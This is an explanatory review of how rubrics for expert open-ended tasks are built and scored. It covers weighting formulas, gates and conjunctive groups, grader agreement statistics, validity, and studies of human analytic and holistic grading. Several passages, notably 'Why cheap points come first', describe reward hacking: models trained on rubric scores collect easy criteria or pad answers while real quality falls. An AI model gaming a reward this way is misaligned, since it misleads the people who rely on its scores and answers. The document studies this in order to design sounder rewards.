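# Rubric design and partial credit for expert-level open-ended tasks

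## What a rubric is and how its points become a score

A rubric is a written set of criteria with rules for turning judgments on them into a score. A criterion is one requirement that a grader judges separately, such as giving the right dose in a treatment plan or citing the controlling case in a legal memo. The idea comes from teaching. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, list three parts of a rubric: the criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a scoring strategy. Their sample rubric, for an annotated bibliography in educational psychology, allots 3 points to the research topic, 4 to references, 7 to annotations, 7 to implications for practice, and 4 to conventions such as spelling. For each criterion, it describes what separates one grade from the next. AI researchers use the word more loosely. Many of their rubrics, which a teacher might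 call checklists, have no levels of quality, only requirements that an answer meets or fails.

Universities use rubrics to mark students in fields from dentistry to teacher education. AI researchers use rubrics to compare models and, more recently, to train them. In both uses, the marking is usually done by an automated grader, a language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 legal and finance professionals write 1,100 questions drawn from their work, with 19,356 criteria in total, and scored 20 chat models on their answers. In training, the rubric score becomes the reward that a model learns to raise. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the score rises while the answers move away from the quality it is meant to measure. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026)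 traces the spread of rubrics from evaluation into training.

### Why an answer key will not do

When a question has one right answer, a grader can mark a response by comparing it with that answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats this as the smallest possible rubric, with a single criterion of weight 1 that a response meets if it matches the known solution or passes the test cases. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) call tasks "non-verifiable" when no exact check of this kind can determine success, which is true of most professional work.

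One PRBench question shows why. A police officer in New Hampshire searched a client's house without a warrant. The client filmed the officer on a phone and was arrested in his own driveway. He now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound, and the task is to find the best defence before trial. Two good lawyers could lead with different arguments and both serve the client well. A third could recommend the right motion for a bad reason, and an answer key containing only the conclusion would give that response full marks. Akyürek and colleagues found that models often reach correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. Asking people which of two answers they prefer avoids using a key, but the resulting ranking is coarse and doesn't show what the losing answer lacked.

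### Holistic or analytic, generic or instance-specific

Holistic scoring gives one overall mark to the whole answer. Analytic scoring marks several criteria separately and then combines the marks. A different question is how many tasks the rubric serves: a generic rubric serves many, an instance-specific rubric only one. People often run these two distinctions together, though either kind of scoring can go with either kind of rubric. Take this invented answer to the New Hampshire question:

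> Move to dismiss the indictment before trial. The First Amendment, which binds the states through the Fourteenth, protects people who record police at work in public, within reasonable limits of time, place and manner. Anyone passing the driveway could have seen and heard the officer. See also State v. Gerring.

A grader could mark it in four ways. The marks are illustrative.

| | Generic rubric | Instance-specific rubric |
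|---|---|---|
| Holistic | "How good is this legal advice, from 1 to 5?" Mark: 3 | "5 = seeks dismissal on federal and state grounds and cites the leading case; 3 = seeks dismissal on the right to record but cites no leading case." Mark: 3 |
| Analytic | Accuracy of law 3 of 4; application to the facts 3 of 4; next steps 1 of 4; clarity 4 of 4. Total: 11 of 16 | Seven yes-or-no criteria about this case, worked through below. Total: 22 of 50 |

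The two analytic totals for the same answer are 0.69 and 0.44 of the points, even though there is no disagreement about what the answer contains. A share of the points is hard to interpret without knowing which points were available.

A generic rubric can still be specific. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets built by AI agents, has 129 criteria, of which 93 apply to every task and 36 only where relevant. Their weights range from 0.08% of the score for the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation. PRBench is instance-specific, so each question has its own 10 to 30 criteria, and those for the wiretapping case would be useless for any other question. The two benchmarks also differ in granularity, which is how finely a rubric divides quality, both by the number of criteria and by the levels within each. Chen and colleagues call criteria "atomic"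 when they are cut down to a single yes-or-no proposition, which is the most granular form of analytic scoring.

A study that compares a generic overall mark with a task-specific list of criteria changes both how specific the rubric is and whether it is divided into criteria, so readers cannot tell from its result which change made the difference.

### The usual formula

A weight is the number of points a criterion adds when an answer meets it, or subtracts if the criterion describes a fault. PRBench lets experts choose any whole number from −10 to +10 except zero. Essential points earn 8 to 10, important ones 4 to 7 and optional extras 1 to 3, with matching negative bands for faults. Here are seven shortened criteria from the wiretapping rubric, applied to the invented answer. The positive weights come from the original rubric. It labels the last criterion "detrimental", a band from −4 to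 −7, and this example uses −5.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites Glik v. Cunniffe, the leading federal appeals case | +10 | No | 0 |
| States the right to record police in public, with its limits | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Recommends dismissal under the First Amendment | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Recommends dismissal under the New Hampshire Constitution | +8 | No | 0 |
| Notes that a driveway is often open to public view | +7 | Yes | 7 |
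| Notes that the state's statute differs from that of Massachusetts | +5 | No | 0 |
| Mentions State v. Gerring | −5 | Yes | −5 |

The usual benchmark score is the points earned, less penalties, divided by the positive points available:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The answer earns 27 of 50 possible points and loses 5, so its score is 22/50, or 0.44. An answer that only mentioned State v. Gerring would get −5/50, or −0.10, which is raised to 0 because scores are limited to between 0 and 1. The upper limit never applies with yes-or-no criteria, because no answer can earn more than all the positive points.

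Benchmarks differ on where they apply the lower limit. Rao and Callison-Burch keep each answer's score between 0 and 1. Akyürek and colleagues let single answers score below 0 and apply the limit only to the average over all questions. For a model that gave just the two answers above, the first rule yields an average of 0.22 and the second 0.17. The gap is small here, but it grows with the number of answers that have negative scores, so comparing figures across benchmarks without checking which rule each one uses seems unwise.

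The wording of a fault also changes the score. "Mentions State v. Gerring", at −5, could become "does not mention State v. Gerring", at +5. The new version is an absence criterion, which an answer meets by avoiding a fault, while an answer meets a presence criterion by including something. The grader's judgments stay the same, but the score is now 27/55, or 0.49, and a blank page earns 5/55. To remove this dependence on wording, Akyürek and colleagues offer a second formula, which measures how far an answer is above the lowest total its rubric allows. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its training reward as points earned plus credit for faults avoided, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. The two formulas are algebraically equivalent, and both give the invented answer 0.49 under either wording.

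Some rubrics give partial credit for a criterion. In an example from *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), two criteria with weights 10 and 5 receive grades of 4 and 2, which gives 50 of a possible 60 weighted points. Penalties totaling 30 points then reduce the score to 20/60, or 33.3%. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) divides 100 points equally among the criteria. On most of its dimensions, it multiplies each share by 1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly meets it, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One model's reply met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, for 35.71 points. Under this scheme an error scores lower than an omission, whereas yes-or-no marking scores them the same unless the rubric has a separate criterion for the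 error.

All these formulas are compensatory because they add points, so success on some criteria makes up for failure on others. Conjunctive scoring gives credit for a group of criteria only when the answer meets all of them. A single rubric line can also work this way. One line in a PRBench finance rubric gives 10 points to an answer that states all four steps for a bank short of cash, and nothing to an answer that states only three. A critical error makes an answer unusable or harmful regardless of what else it contains. PRBench assigns such errors −8 to −10 points, but when points are summed, meeting one essential criterion elsewhere can cancel the penalty.

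### Do graders agree?

Reliability is how consistently scores repeat across graders, occasions and tasks. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) distinguish it from the related idea of agreement, which is how close two sets of judgments are. Reliability also requires the judgments to differentiate between cases. If two graders gave every memo 0.5, they would agree perfectly, but their scores would not be reliable because they would not separate better memos from worse ones.

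Three statistics recur in this literature, and one example from Vanbelle and colleagues can illustrate all three. Two obstetricians each classified the same 20 fetal heart traces as abnormal or normal. If "abnormal" stands for "met" and "normal" for "not met", the obstetricians are equivalent to two graders judging one criterion on 20 answers.

| | Grader C: met | Grader C: not met |
|---|---|---|
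| Grader A: met | 6 | 0 |
| Grader A: not met | 3 | 11 |

**Percentage agreement** is the share of cases where the two verdicts match, here 17 of 20, or 85%. It makes graders look more reliable than they are when one verdict dominates, since two people who nearly always say "not met" will agree most of the time without reading closely.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for chance agreement. Grader A said "met" in 30% of cases and grader C in 45%. If each had assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would be expected to agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of cases. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. The graders actually agreed on 85% of cases, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

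**Macro-F1** scores each verdict separately and averages the results, so that a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The F1 for a verdict is twice the number of cases where both graders chose it, divided by the total number of times the two graders chose it. For "met" that is 12/15, or 0.80, and for "not met" 22/25, or 0.88, so macro-F1 is 0.84. A second formula, also called macro-F1, averages precision over the two verdicts, does the same for recall, and then combines the two averages. Precision is the share of one grader's uses of a verdict that the other confirms, and recall is the share of the other's uses that the first grader found. This formula gives 0.86 here. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that the two can differ by as much as 0.5.

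Percentage agreement and kappa can differ widely. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item, with a kappa of 0.027 (in Fleiss's version, for more than two raters). Nearly all the verdicts were the same, so the raters would have agreed about 97% of the time by chance alone. In a more ordinary case, Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models grade reports by AI research tools. The models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53.

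For expert work, a grader's agreement with experts is best compared with how well experts agree with each other. On 101 PRBench tasks, two experts judging whether answers met each criterion reached an average kappa of 0.589 and a macro-F1 of 0.813. The automated grader that Akyürek and colleagues chose, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 0.603 and 0.801 against the experts, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. But the experts' own agreement was limited, since a kappa of 0.589 means they disagreed about 41% as often as chance would predict.

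### What the score can be taken to mean

Validity is how well the evidence supports what a score is taken to mean. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on scores, not of the test itself. A score of 0.44 on the wiretapping question may be good evidence that an answer covers less than half, by weight, of what one lawyer thought it should. The claim that the model that wrote the answer is unfit to advise a client needs separate evidence. High agreement between graders cannot provide that evidence, because graders can agree perfectly on whether an answer meets the wrong criteria.

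Messick names two threats and says both are present in every assessment. *Construct underrepresentation* means the test leaves out part of what matters. The seven criteria above, for example, omit a line from the full PRBench rubric that gives 9 points for arguing that the indictment fails if it does not allege a knowing state of mind. An excellent memo built on this defence could therefore earn almost nothing.

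*Construct-irrelevant variance* is variation in scores caused by something the test isn't meant to measure. It can lower or raise scores. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge written in such hard prose that poor readers fail it. His example of irrelevant easiness is a reading passage that some candidates already know well. A rubric made of presence criteria is vulnerable to irrelevant easiness, since an answer that lists every doctrine its writer can recall will earn points for mentions that no client could use.

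Deciding what is irrelevant takes judgment, and Messick calls it "tricky and contentious". Skill in explaining mathematics might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, a memo that states the rule correctly but doesn't name Glik v. Cunniffe loses 10 points, which is fair if the score measures readiness to file a motion but much harder to defend if it measures knowledge of the law.

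## Theory: what adding points assumes about errors

Adding points fixes how much each mistake counts relative to the others. Missing a 10-point criterion lowers the score as much as missing five 2-point criteria, no matter what else the answer contains. An invented example is a 45-point rubric for grading advice to a parent whose two-month-old baby has a fever.

| Criteria | Number | Weight of each | Points |
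|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: tells the parent to get urgent medical care | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Important: for example, warns against giving medicine before a doctor has seen the baby | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Minor: for example, suggests light clothing | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The weights fall within the bands that PRBench sets for essential, important and optional points. An answer that meets every criterion except the advice to get urgent care scores 35/45, or 78%. An answer that gives this advice and covers all the important points but none of the minor ones also scores 78%, though few doctors would call the two equally good.

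The problem is worse with equal weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of an answer that names the wrong capital of France but still outscores the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Unequal weights change how much credit on other criteria it takes to offset an error, but the error can still be offset.

Adding points also assumes that no fault changes the value of the rest of the answer. That seems reasonable for the minor criteria, since a tip about clothing is worth about the same with or without a tip about room temperature. The assumption fails for the critical criterion, because good advice on home care may be worth nothing, or do harm, if it keeps the parent at home.

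### Five remedies on the same rubric

The table shows how five answers score under the plain sum and under five alternatives.

| Scoring rule | Misses only the critical criterion | Misses one important criterion | Misses one minor criterion | Misses all five minor criteria | Meets only the critical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 78% | 89% | 96% | 78% | 22% |
| Critical weight raised to 35 | 50% | 93% | 97% | 86% | 50% |
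| 10-point penalty for missing the critical criterion | 56% | 89% | 96% | 78% | 22% |
| Total capped at 50% if the critical criterion fails | 50% | 89% | 96% | 78% | 22% |
| Gate: zero if the critical criterion fails | 0% | 89% | 96% | 78% | 22% |
| Two conjunctive groups | 22% | 22% | 78% | 78% | 0% |

A larger weight on the critical criterion can guarantee the right order. The other criteria total 35 points, so any critical weight above 35 puts every answer with the urgent advice ahead of every answer without it. But the other criteria then count for less. Lowering the score of an answer that omits only the urgent advice to 22% would take a weight of 122.5, and a reply consisting only of "go to hospital now" would then score 78%.

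**A penalty** does not change the scores of safe answers under the usual formula, because the positive points in the denominator stay the same. Under the formula that also credits avoided faults, a 10-point penalty for the omission has exactly the same effect as raising the critical weight to 20, and the score is 35/55, or 64%. If the penalty applies only to telling the parent to wait, an answer that says nothing about urgency keeps its 78%. Because a penalty is still part of a sum, meeting five minor criteria fully offsets it.

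**A cap** limits what an unsafe answer can earn, but that answer can still outscore a safe one. An answer that meets the critical criterion and two important ones scores 20/45, or 44%, while an answer that omits only the urgent advice scores 50%. The cap also hides differences between unsafe answers, since one that misses two important criteria as well as the critical one still scores 50%.

**A gate** prevents points on other criteria from making up for failing the critical one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses one in training, setting the weighted sum to zero if an answer scores below half on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. A gate doesn't distinguish among the answers that fail it, so a nearly complete answer can score the same as a blank one. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a softer version that rewards an easy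 objective only once a harder one passes a threshold. If the ten minor points counted only when the critical criterion was met, the answer without urgent advice would score 25/45, or 56%.

**Conjunctive groups** have this formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which concerns models trained on rubric scores:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not. One missing criterion turns the group's product to zero. The table puts the critical and important criteria in one group worth 35 points and the minor ones in another worth 10. Missing the critical criterion then leaves 10/45, or 22%.

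But missing one minor criterion now leaves only 78%, the score the sum gave for missing the critical one. Missing an important criterion lowers the score as much as missing the critical one, because weights inside a group no longer matter. An answer that meets the critical criterion and four of the five important ones, but no minor ones, scores zero, compared with 67% under the sum. An answer that meets only the five minor criteria scores 22% under both methods.

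The result depends on how the rubric's author groups the criteria. If the critical criterion were in a group by itself, missing it would again leave a score of 78%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also adds a "failure clause" to each group, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that loses all of the group's points. This lets the rubric penalize faults that no criterion mentions. Points are still added across groups, however, so points from one group can make up for those lost in another.

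### Failure score retention

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, an audit of expert-written rubrics, propose a measure of how cheaply an answer can fail. Failure score retention is the largest share of the score that survives failing exactly one essential criterion while satisfying all the others:

$$\text{FSR} = \max_{i \in C}\left(1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_j |w_j|}\right)$$

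$C$ is the set of essential criteria, which a panel identifies by majority vote during the audit. The maximum always comes from the lightest essential criterion. If only the urgent advice is essential, retention on the fever rubric is 35/45, or 78%. If the important criteria are essential too, it is 40/45, or 89%.

So the measure depends heavily on which criteria the panel calls essential. Raising the critical weight to 35 lowers retention to 50% if that criterion alone is essential, but unexpectedly raises it from 89% to 93% if all six are, because each important criterion now holds a smaller share of a larger total.

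Long rubrics also have high retention whatever their weights. With $n$ essential criteria, the lightest can hold at most $1/n$ of the points, so retention is at least $1 - 1/n$, which is 83% for six essential criteria and 95% for twenty. In *MBABench-2.0*, a spreadsheet that failed only the heaviest criterion would keep about 90% of the points. High retention may therefore simply mean that the rubric is long and the score is a sum, so it doesn't prove that someone chose the weights badly.

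Aich and colleagues did not measure penalties, gates or other non-additive rules, but the same question applies to them. When all six criteria are essential, retention is still 89% with a gate on the critical criterion alone, because an answer that misses an important criterion loses no more points than it would without the gate. The conjunctive groups lower retention to 22%.

### Why cheap points come first

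So far the answers have been fixed. A student who has seen the marking scheme, or a training procedure that adjusts a model, will change the answers to raise the score. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an answer meets criterion $i$. With positive weights, the expected score under a sum and the gain from raising one probability are

$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[s]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

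When points are added, meeting a criterion earns a fixed number of them, regardless of how hard the criterion is or whether the answer meets any of the others. An optimiser with limited effort should therefore work on the criteria that give the most points per unit of effort.

Suppose it takes 10 units of effort to go from never to always recognising that the baby needs urgent care, and 1 unit to learn each minor tip. If the critical criterion is worth 10 points and each tip is worth 2, the critical criterion earns 1 point per unit of effort and the tips earn 2. The optimiser learns the tips first, even though the experts gave the critical criterion five times the weight. The critical criterion would need a weight above 20 to be learned first. This happens because the optimiser responds to weight divided by effort, and the experts may never have considered effort when they were asked how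 much each criterion matters.

Liu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with training rewards in general. When one objective is much easier than another, a model may concentrate on the easier one even if the harder one has the larger weight. Their softer gate is meant to address this problem.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its version of the argument as a claim about the objective, not a proof of where training ends up. There are only ten minor points to collect, so an optimiser with effort to spare would go on to meet the critical criterion. Lasting damage requires something more, such as effort running out or the easy material obscuring the important material. The second could happen if the advice to go to hospital comes after two pages about clothing and room temperature.

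Conjunctive groups change the gain. If the answer meets each criterion independently of the others, the gain from criterion $i$ in group $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

Meeting a criterion now raises the expected score in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group is met. The next table shows how many points out of 45 the model gains, on average, when it goes from never meeting a criterion to always meeting it. In both group columns, the model currently meets the critical criterion 20% of the time.

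| Criterion | Plain sum | Groups, model meets the others 80% of the time | Groups, model meets the others 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | 11.5 | 1.1 |
| One important | 5 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| One minor | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 |

For the stronger model, grouping works much as its designers intend. The critical criterion is the weakest part of its group, and meeting it now adds four times as much to the score as meeting an important one, instead of twice as much. But the minor criteria have also doubled in value, because each is close to completing its own group, and at 1 unit of effort each they still add more to the score per unit of effort. For the weaker model, learning to recommend urgent care adds only about a tenth of what it did under the sum. Strict grouping can therefore take away the reward for the most important lesson when the model has the most to learn. In practice,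 responses tend to meet or miss criteria together, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern probably holds.

A theoretical result also favours sums. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. An hour of study adds 2 units to both the test and the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating and copying each raise one mark faster than studying does, but matching an hour of study on both marks takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. Some weighting of test and homework therefore makes studying the student's best choice. If cheating and copying each added 5 units an hour, matching an hour of study would take only 48 minutes, and no weighting would make studying the best choice.

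Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that if any monotone rule can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum can. A rule is monotone if better marks never lower the score and some improvement always raises it. On this view, the evaluator should look for criteria that good work satisfies together and padding does not, before looking for a cleverer way to add them up.

It is doubtful how far this applies to rubrics, because the theorem assumes that marks rise smoothly with diminishing returns and that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects them. Yes-or-no criteria don't rise smoothly, and a gate isn't monotone in the theorem's sense, because many improvements below the threshold don't change the score. The theorem also establishes only that suitable weights exist, and these need not be the weights an expert would choose when asked what matters.

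### Stated weights and effective weights

A criterion can affect a ranking only if some answers meet it and others don't. Suppose 98% of answers to the parent recommend urgent care, and half meet each important or minor criterion. The chance that two randomly chosen answers differ on a criterion is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that meet it. Multiplying this chance by the criterion's weight gives the average number of points by which the criterion separates two answers.

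| Criterion | Stated weight | Share of answers that meet it | Chance that two answers differ | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | 98% | 3.9% | 0.4 |
| One important | 5 | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| One minor | 2 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

By this measure, the critical criterion influences the ranking less than a tip about clothing does. The same is true if nearly every answer fails it. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) reports an extreme case from Heidelberg's medical faculty. Students needed a case report and two other practical assessments for course credit, but everyone passed all three, so the analysis of pass-or-fail decisions left those assessments out.

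The same problem can occur in training. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several answers to the same question and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If 98% of answers meet the critical criterion, about 85% of groups of eight contain no answer that fails it. In those groups the criterion adds the same 10 points to every answer, and subtracting the average removes them. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn musical scores into programs, notes the reverse problem, in which parts of a reward that vary a lot can dominate the total regardless of the intended weights.

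*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells rubric writers to remove any criterion that does almost nothing to separate answers once the others are applied. This makes sense if the only purpose is to rank the current answers. If the purpose is to certify that an answer is safe, a criterion that 98% of answers meet may be the one most worth keeping, because it identifies the 2% that fail.

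Criteria can also overlap. If long answers tend to include all five minor tips and short ones none, the tips behave like a single 10-point criterion about length. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows that a component makes an unambiguous contribution to the variance of a total only if the components are uncorrelated. When criteria are correlated, there is no single correct figure for how much each one counts.

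The grader also affects how much influence each criterion has. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study automated graders that return a degree of confidence. They define a criterion's gain as the grader's average score for answers that truly meet it, minus its average score for answers that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its stated weight times this gain. If a grader averages 0.6 and 0.4 on the critical criterion (stated weight 10) but 0.9 and 0.1 on a minor one (stated weight 2), the effective weights are 2.0 and 1.6, so the five-to-one ratio shrinks to 1.25 to one.

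Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, and accuracy fell in five of their six comparisons. On one dataset, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Part of the reason is that a criterion often has a small gain because the grader can hardly tell answers that meet it from answers that don't, and dividing by a small number magnifies the noise. Unequal influence can be useful if it favours the judgments that the grader makes well.

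### The case for adding points

Assessors often want high marks in one area to compensate for low marks in another. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, from the American testing organisation ETS, describes a student who needs 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra and scores 20 and 36. The student fails if both passes are compulsory, but passes if the marks are added, because the required total is 56. ETS thinks adding makes sense in many academic subjects, because people aren't equally good at everything and strengths often make up for weaknesses. It doesn't make sense for an English learner who reads very well but can't speak.

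Sums also keep more information. The fever rubric can produce 42 different totals under a plain sum, but only four (0%, 22%, 78% and 100%) when scored as two conjunctive groups.

Grading mistakes also affect scores less under the sum than under the groups. Suppose a grader gets each verdict wrong 5% of the time, independently, and marks a perfect answer. Under the sum, the answer averages 95%, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Under the groups, the grader finds all six critical and important criteria met only 74% of the time, and the answer's score averages 74%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. One wrong verdict lowers the score by at most 22 points under the sum and by as much as 78 under the groups.

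ETS warns that when candidates must pass every part, "the least reliable score controls" the outcome. Even reliable parts may not be enough. Möltner and colleagues analysed Heidelberg data on 147 students who had to pass two written examinations and a practical one. Each examination had a reliability above 0.75, but their model estimated a kappa of only 0.49 between the overall decision and the students' true standing, and 0.47 between the decisions from two equivalent sets of examinations. Low failure rates were a large part of the reason, because only seven students failed anything, and when failures are so rare, a few errors lower kappa substantially.

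A gate on a single criterion is less fragile than a large group. With the same 5% error rate, it wrongly gives zero to one perfect answer in 20. Three independent graders deciding by majority would cut that to about one in 140, and they would repeat only one verdict instead of eleven. This seems the better choice where one fault makes an answer useless. The lower error rate depends on the graders being independent, though, and three copies of the same model may well make the same mistake.

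### What theory cannot settle

Some licensing examinations fail a candidate for a single critical error. Someone who knows the work has to decide which criteria are critical, because they can't be identified by arithmetic.

An invented example can't show how often the choice of rule matters. If answers that miss the critical criterion are usually poor in other ways, every rule will put them near the bottom. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only the weights and the way scores were combined through a hierarchy, and found no consistent improvement. New weights are a milder change than a gate, but the result is a reason not to assume that a flaw visible in an example does much damage in practice.

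The incentive argument also needs evidence, because it predicts where an optimiser will gain points but is much less useful for deciding how strict a remedy should be. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested conjunctive groups in training, partial credit within each group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit.

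## Experiments with human graders: one overall mark or several

Rules for combining points are useful only if graders can judge the criteria separately and the result is worth the extra work. Education researchers have tested this by having people mark the same work analytically (one mark per criterion) and holistically (one overall mark) and comparing how well the graders agree.

Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, randomly assigned 24 teachers from schools in one region of Sweden to analytic grading (13 teachers) or holistic grading (11). All of them graded the same four 12-year-old pupils on the same 16 pieces of writing in English as a foreign language, which included a relative's biography, an argument about food waste and a text message. The analytic group received one assignment at a time over a semester, graded each response, and drew on those grades when deciding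 each pupil's final grade. The holistic group received everything at once and gave only final grades. The figures are averages over pairs of teachers in the same group.

| | Analytic | Holistic |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade | 66% | 46% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Within one grade of each other | 94% | 90% |
| Rank correlation (1 = same order of pupils) | 0.97 | 0.94 |

"Analytic" has an unusual meaning here. The teachers divided the evidence by assignment and never gave separate marks for vocabulary or organisation, so the result supports breaking a large judgment into smaller ones but is only indirect evidence about rubrics. The analytic group also spent more time with the work. And with four pupils, disagreement over one awkward case can move the agreement figure by up to 25 percentage points, which is more than the whole gap between the groups. (The paper also counts 91 pairs of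 teachers in the analytic group, although 13 people make only 78.)

In their written justifications, both groups of teachers mentioned much the same qualities, and about 40% of all mentions concerned style. Both groups also put the pupils in nearly the same order. But the teachers disagreed about which grade a given performance deserved, perhaps because, as Jönsson and Balan suggest, they weighted the criteria differently when forming an overall view.

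A larger experiment gave a similar result. *Analytic or holistic?* (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021) randomly assigned 74 teachers of English or mathematics to analytic or holistic grading. Agreement was higher with analytic grading in both subjects, though the difference was statistically significant only in English. But the holistic graders cited criteria more often in their justifications, while the analytic graders were much more likely to mention grade levels without naming any criterion. The analytic graders may have worked out the final grade from earlier ones, which can raise agreement without making the final grade more accurate.

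### What the extra time buys

Klein and colleagues (1998) came closer to testing rubrics themselves, using science tasks from California's education department. Kuo (2007) reports their results in *Which Rubric is More Suitable for NSS Liberal Studies?*, a review meant to help Hong Kong's examinations authority choose a marking method. The sample was 168 pupils in grade 5, 98 in grade 8 and 102 in grade 10. Four or five pairs of readers marked the same sets of answers with both a holistic and an analytic rubric, on three dimensions. In every comparison, the readers' marks correlated more closely when they used the analytic rubric.

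Analytic marking was also much slower. It took an average of 17.5 minutes per pupil in grade 5, against 6.4 for holistic marking, and 14.6 against 3.1 in grade 8. An examination board could spend the difference on extra holistic readers and average their marks. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over $k$ readers from the correlation $r$ between two of them:

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

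One analytic reading takes as long as 2.7 holistic readings in grade 5 and 4.7 in grade 8. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for those numbers. Kuo gives no times for grade 10.

| Grade and dimension | One analytic reader | One holistic reader | Holistic readers for the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, conceptual | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 5, performance | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
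| 5, application | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 8, conceptual | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| 8, performance | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 8, application | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| 10, conceptual | 0.75 | 0.65 | |
| 10, performance | 0.82 | 0.38 | |
| 10, application | 0.70 | 0.63 | |

For equal reading time, several quick overall marks do slightly better than one careful analytic mark on the conceptual and application dimensions, but clearly worse on performance. The calculation optimistically assumes that readers make independent mistakes, and it ignores the cost of finding and training more readers. However, Kuo cites a comparison by Bauer (1981) in which analytic scoring of school essays took twice as long to teach as holistic scoring and four times as long to carry out.

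*The Utility of Multiple Raters and Tasks in Science Performance Assessments* describes hands-on science tests taken by fifth and eighth graders in California. Adding a second rater for each task barely improved the reliability of a pupil's total score, while adding tasks improved it substantially. When the aim is to measure a pupil rather than mark one answer, the time saved by holistic scoring is probably best used to add tasks, not raters.

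### Training and sample answers

Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review of 75 studies is usually cited for the claim that analytic rubrics are more reliable. According to Kuo, it concluded that reliability improves when the rubric is analytic and specific to the topic, and when raters also have training and exemplars (sample answers that illustrate the standard). But Jönsson and Balan cite the same review as finding that most of the assessments still fell below the threshold for acceptable reliability. They also cite a later review by Brookhart and Chen, who think rubrics can produce reliable marks if the criteria and level descriptions are clear and focused and the raters are adequately trained.

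Reddy and Andrade reviewed 20 studies of rubrics in universities and found that graders who use them tend to interpret student work fairly similarly. Research on validity had mostly examined whether a rubric's language was clear and appropriate, and they asked for more attention to validity and more rigorous methods. Most rubrics in the university literature are analytic, and studies report favourable results for every type, so comparing studies does little to show which type is better.

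It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from dividing the mark, because a new rubric usually comes with new training. Waltman, Kahn and Koency (1998) changed both the format and the training when they compared two ways of scoring six middle-school science tasks. They called one method "analytic impression" but said that both could count as focused holistic scoring, so the labels may not accurately describe what the raters did.

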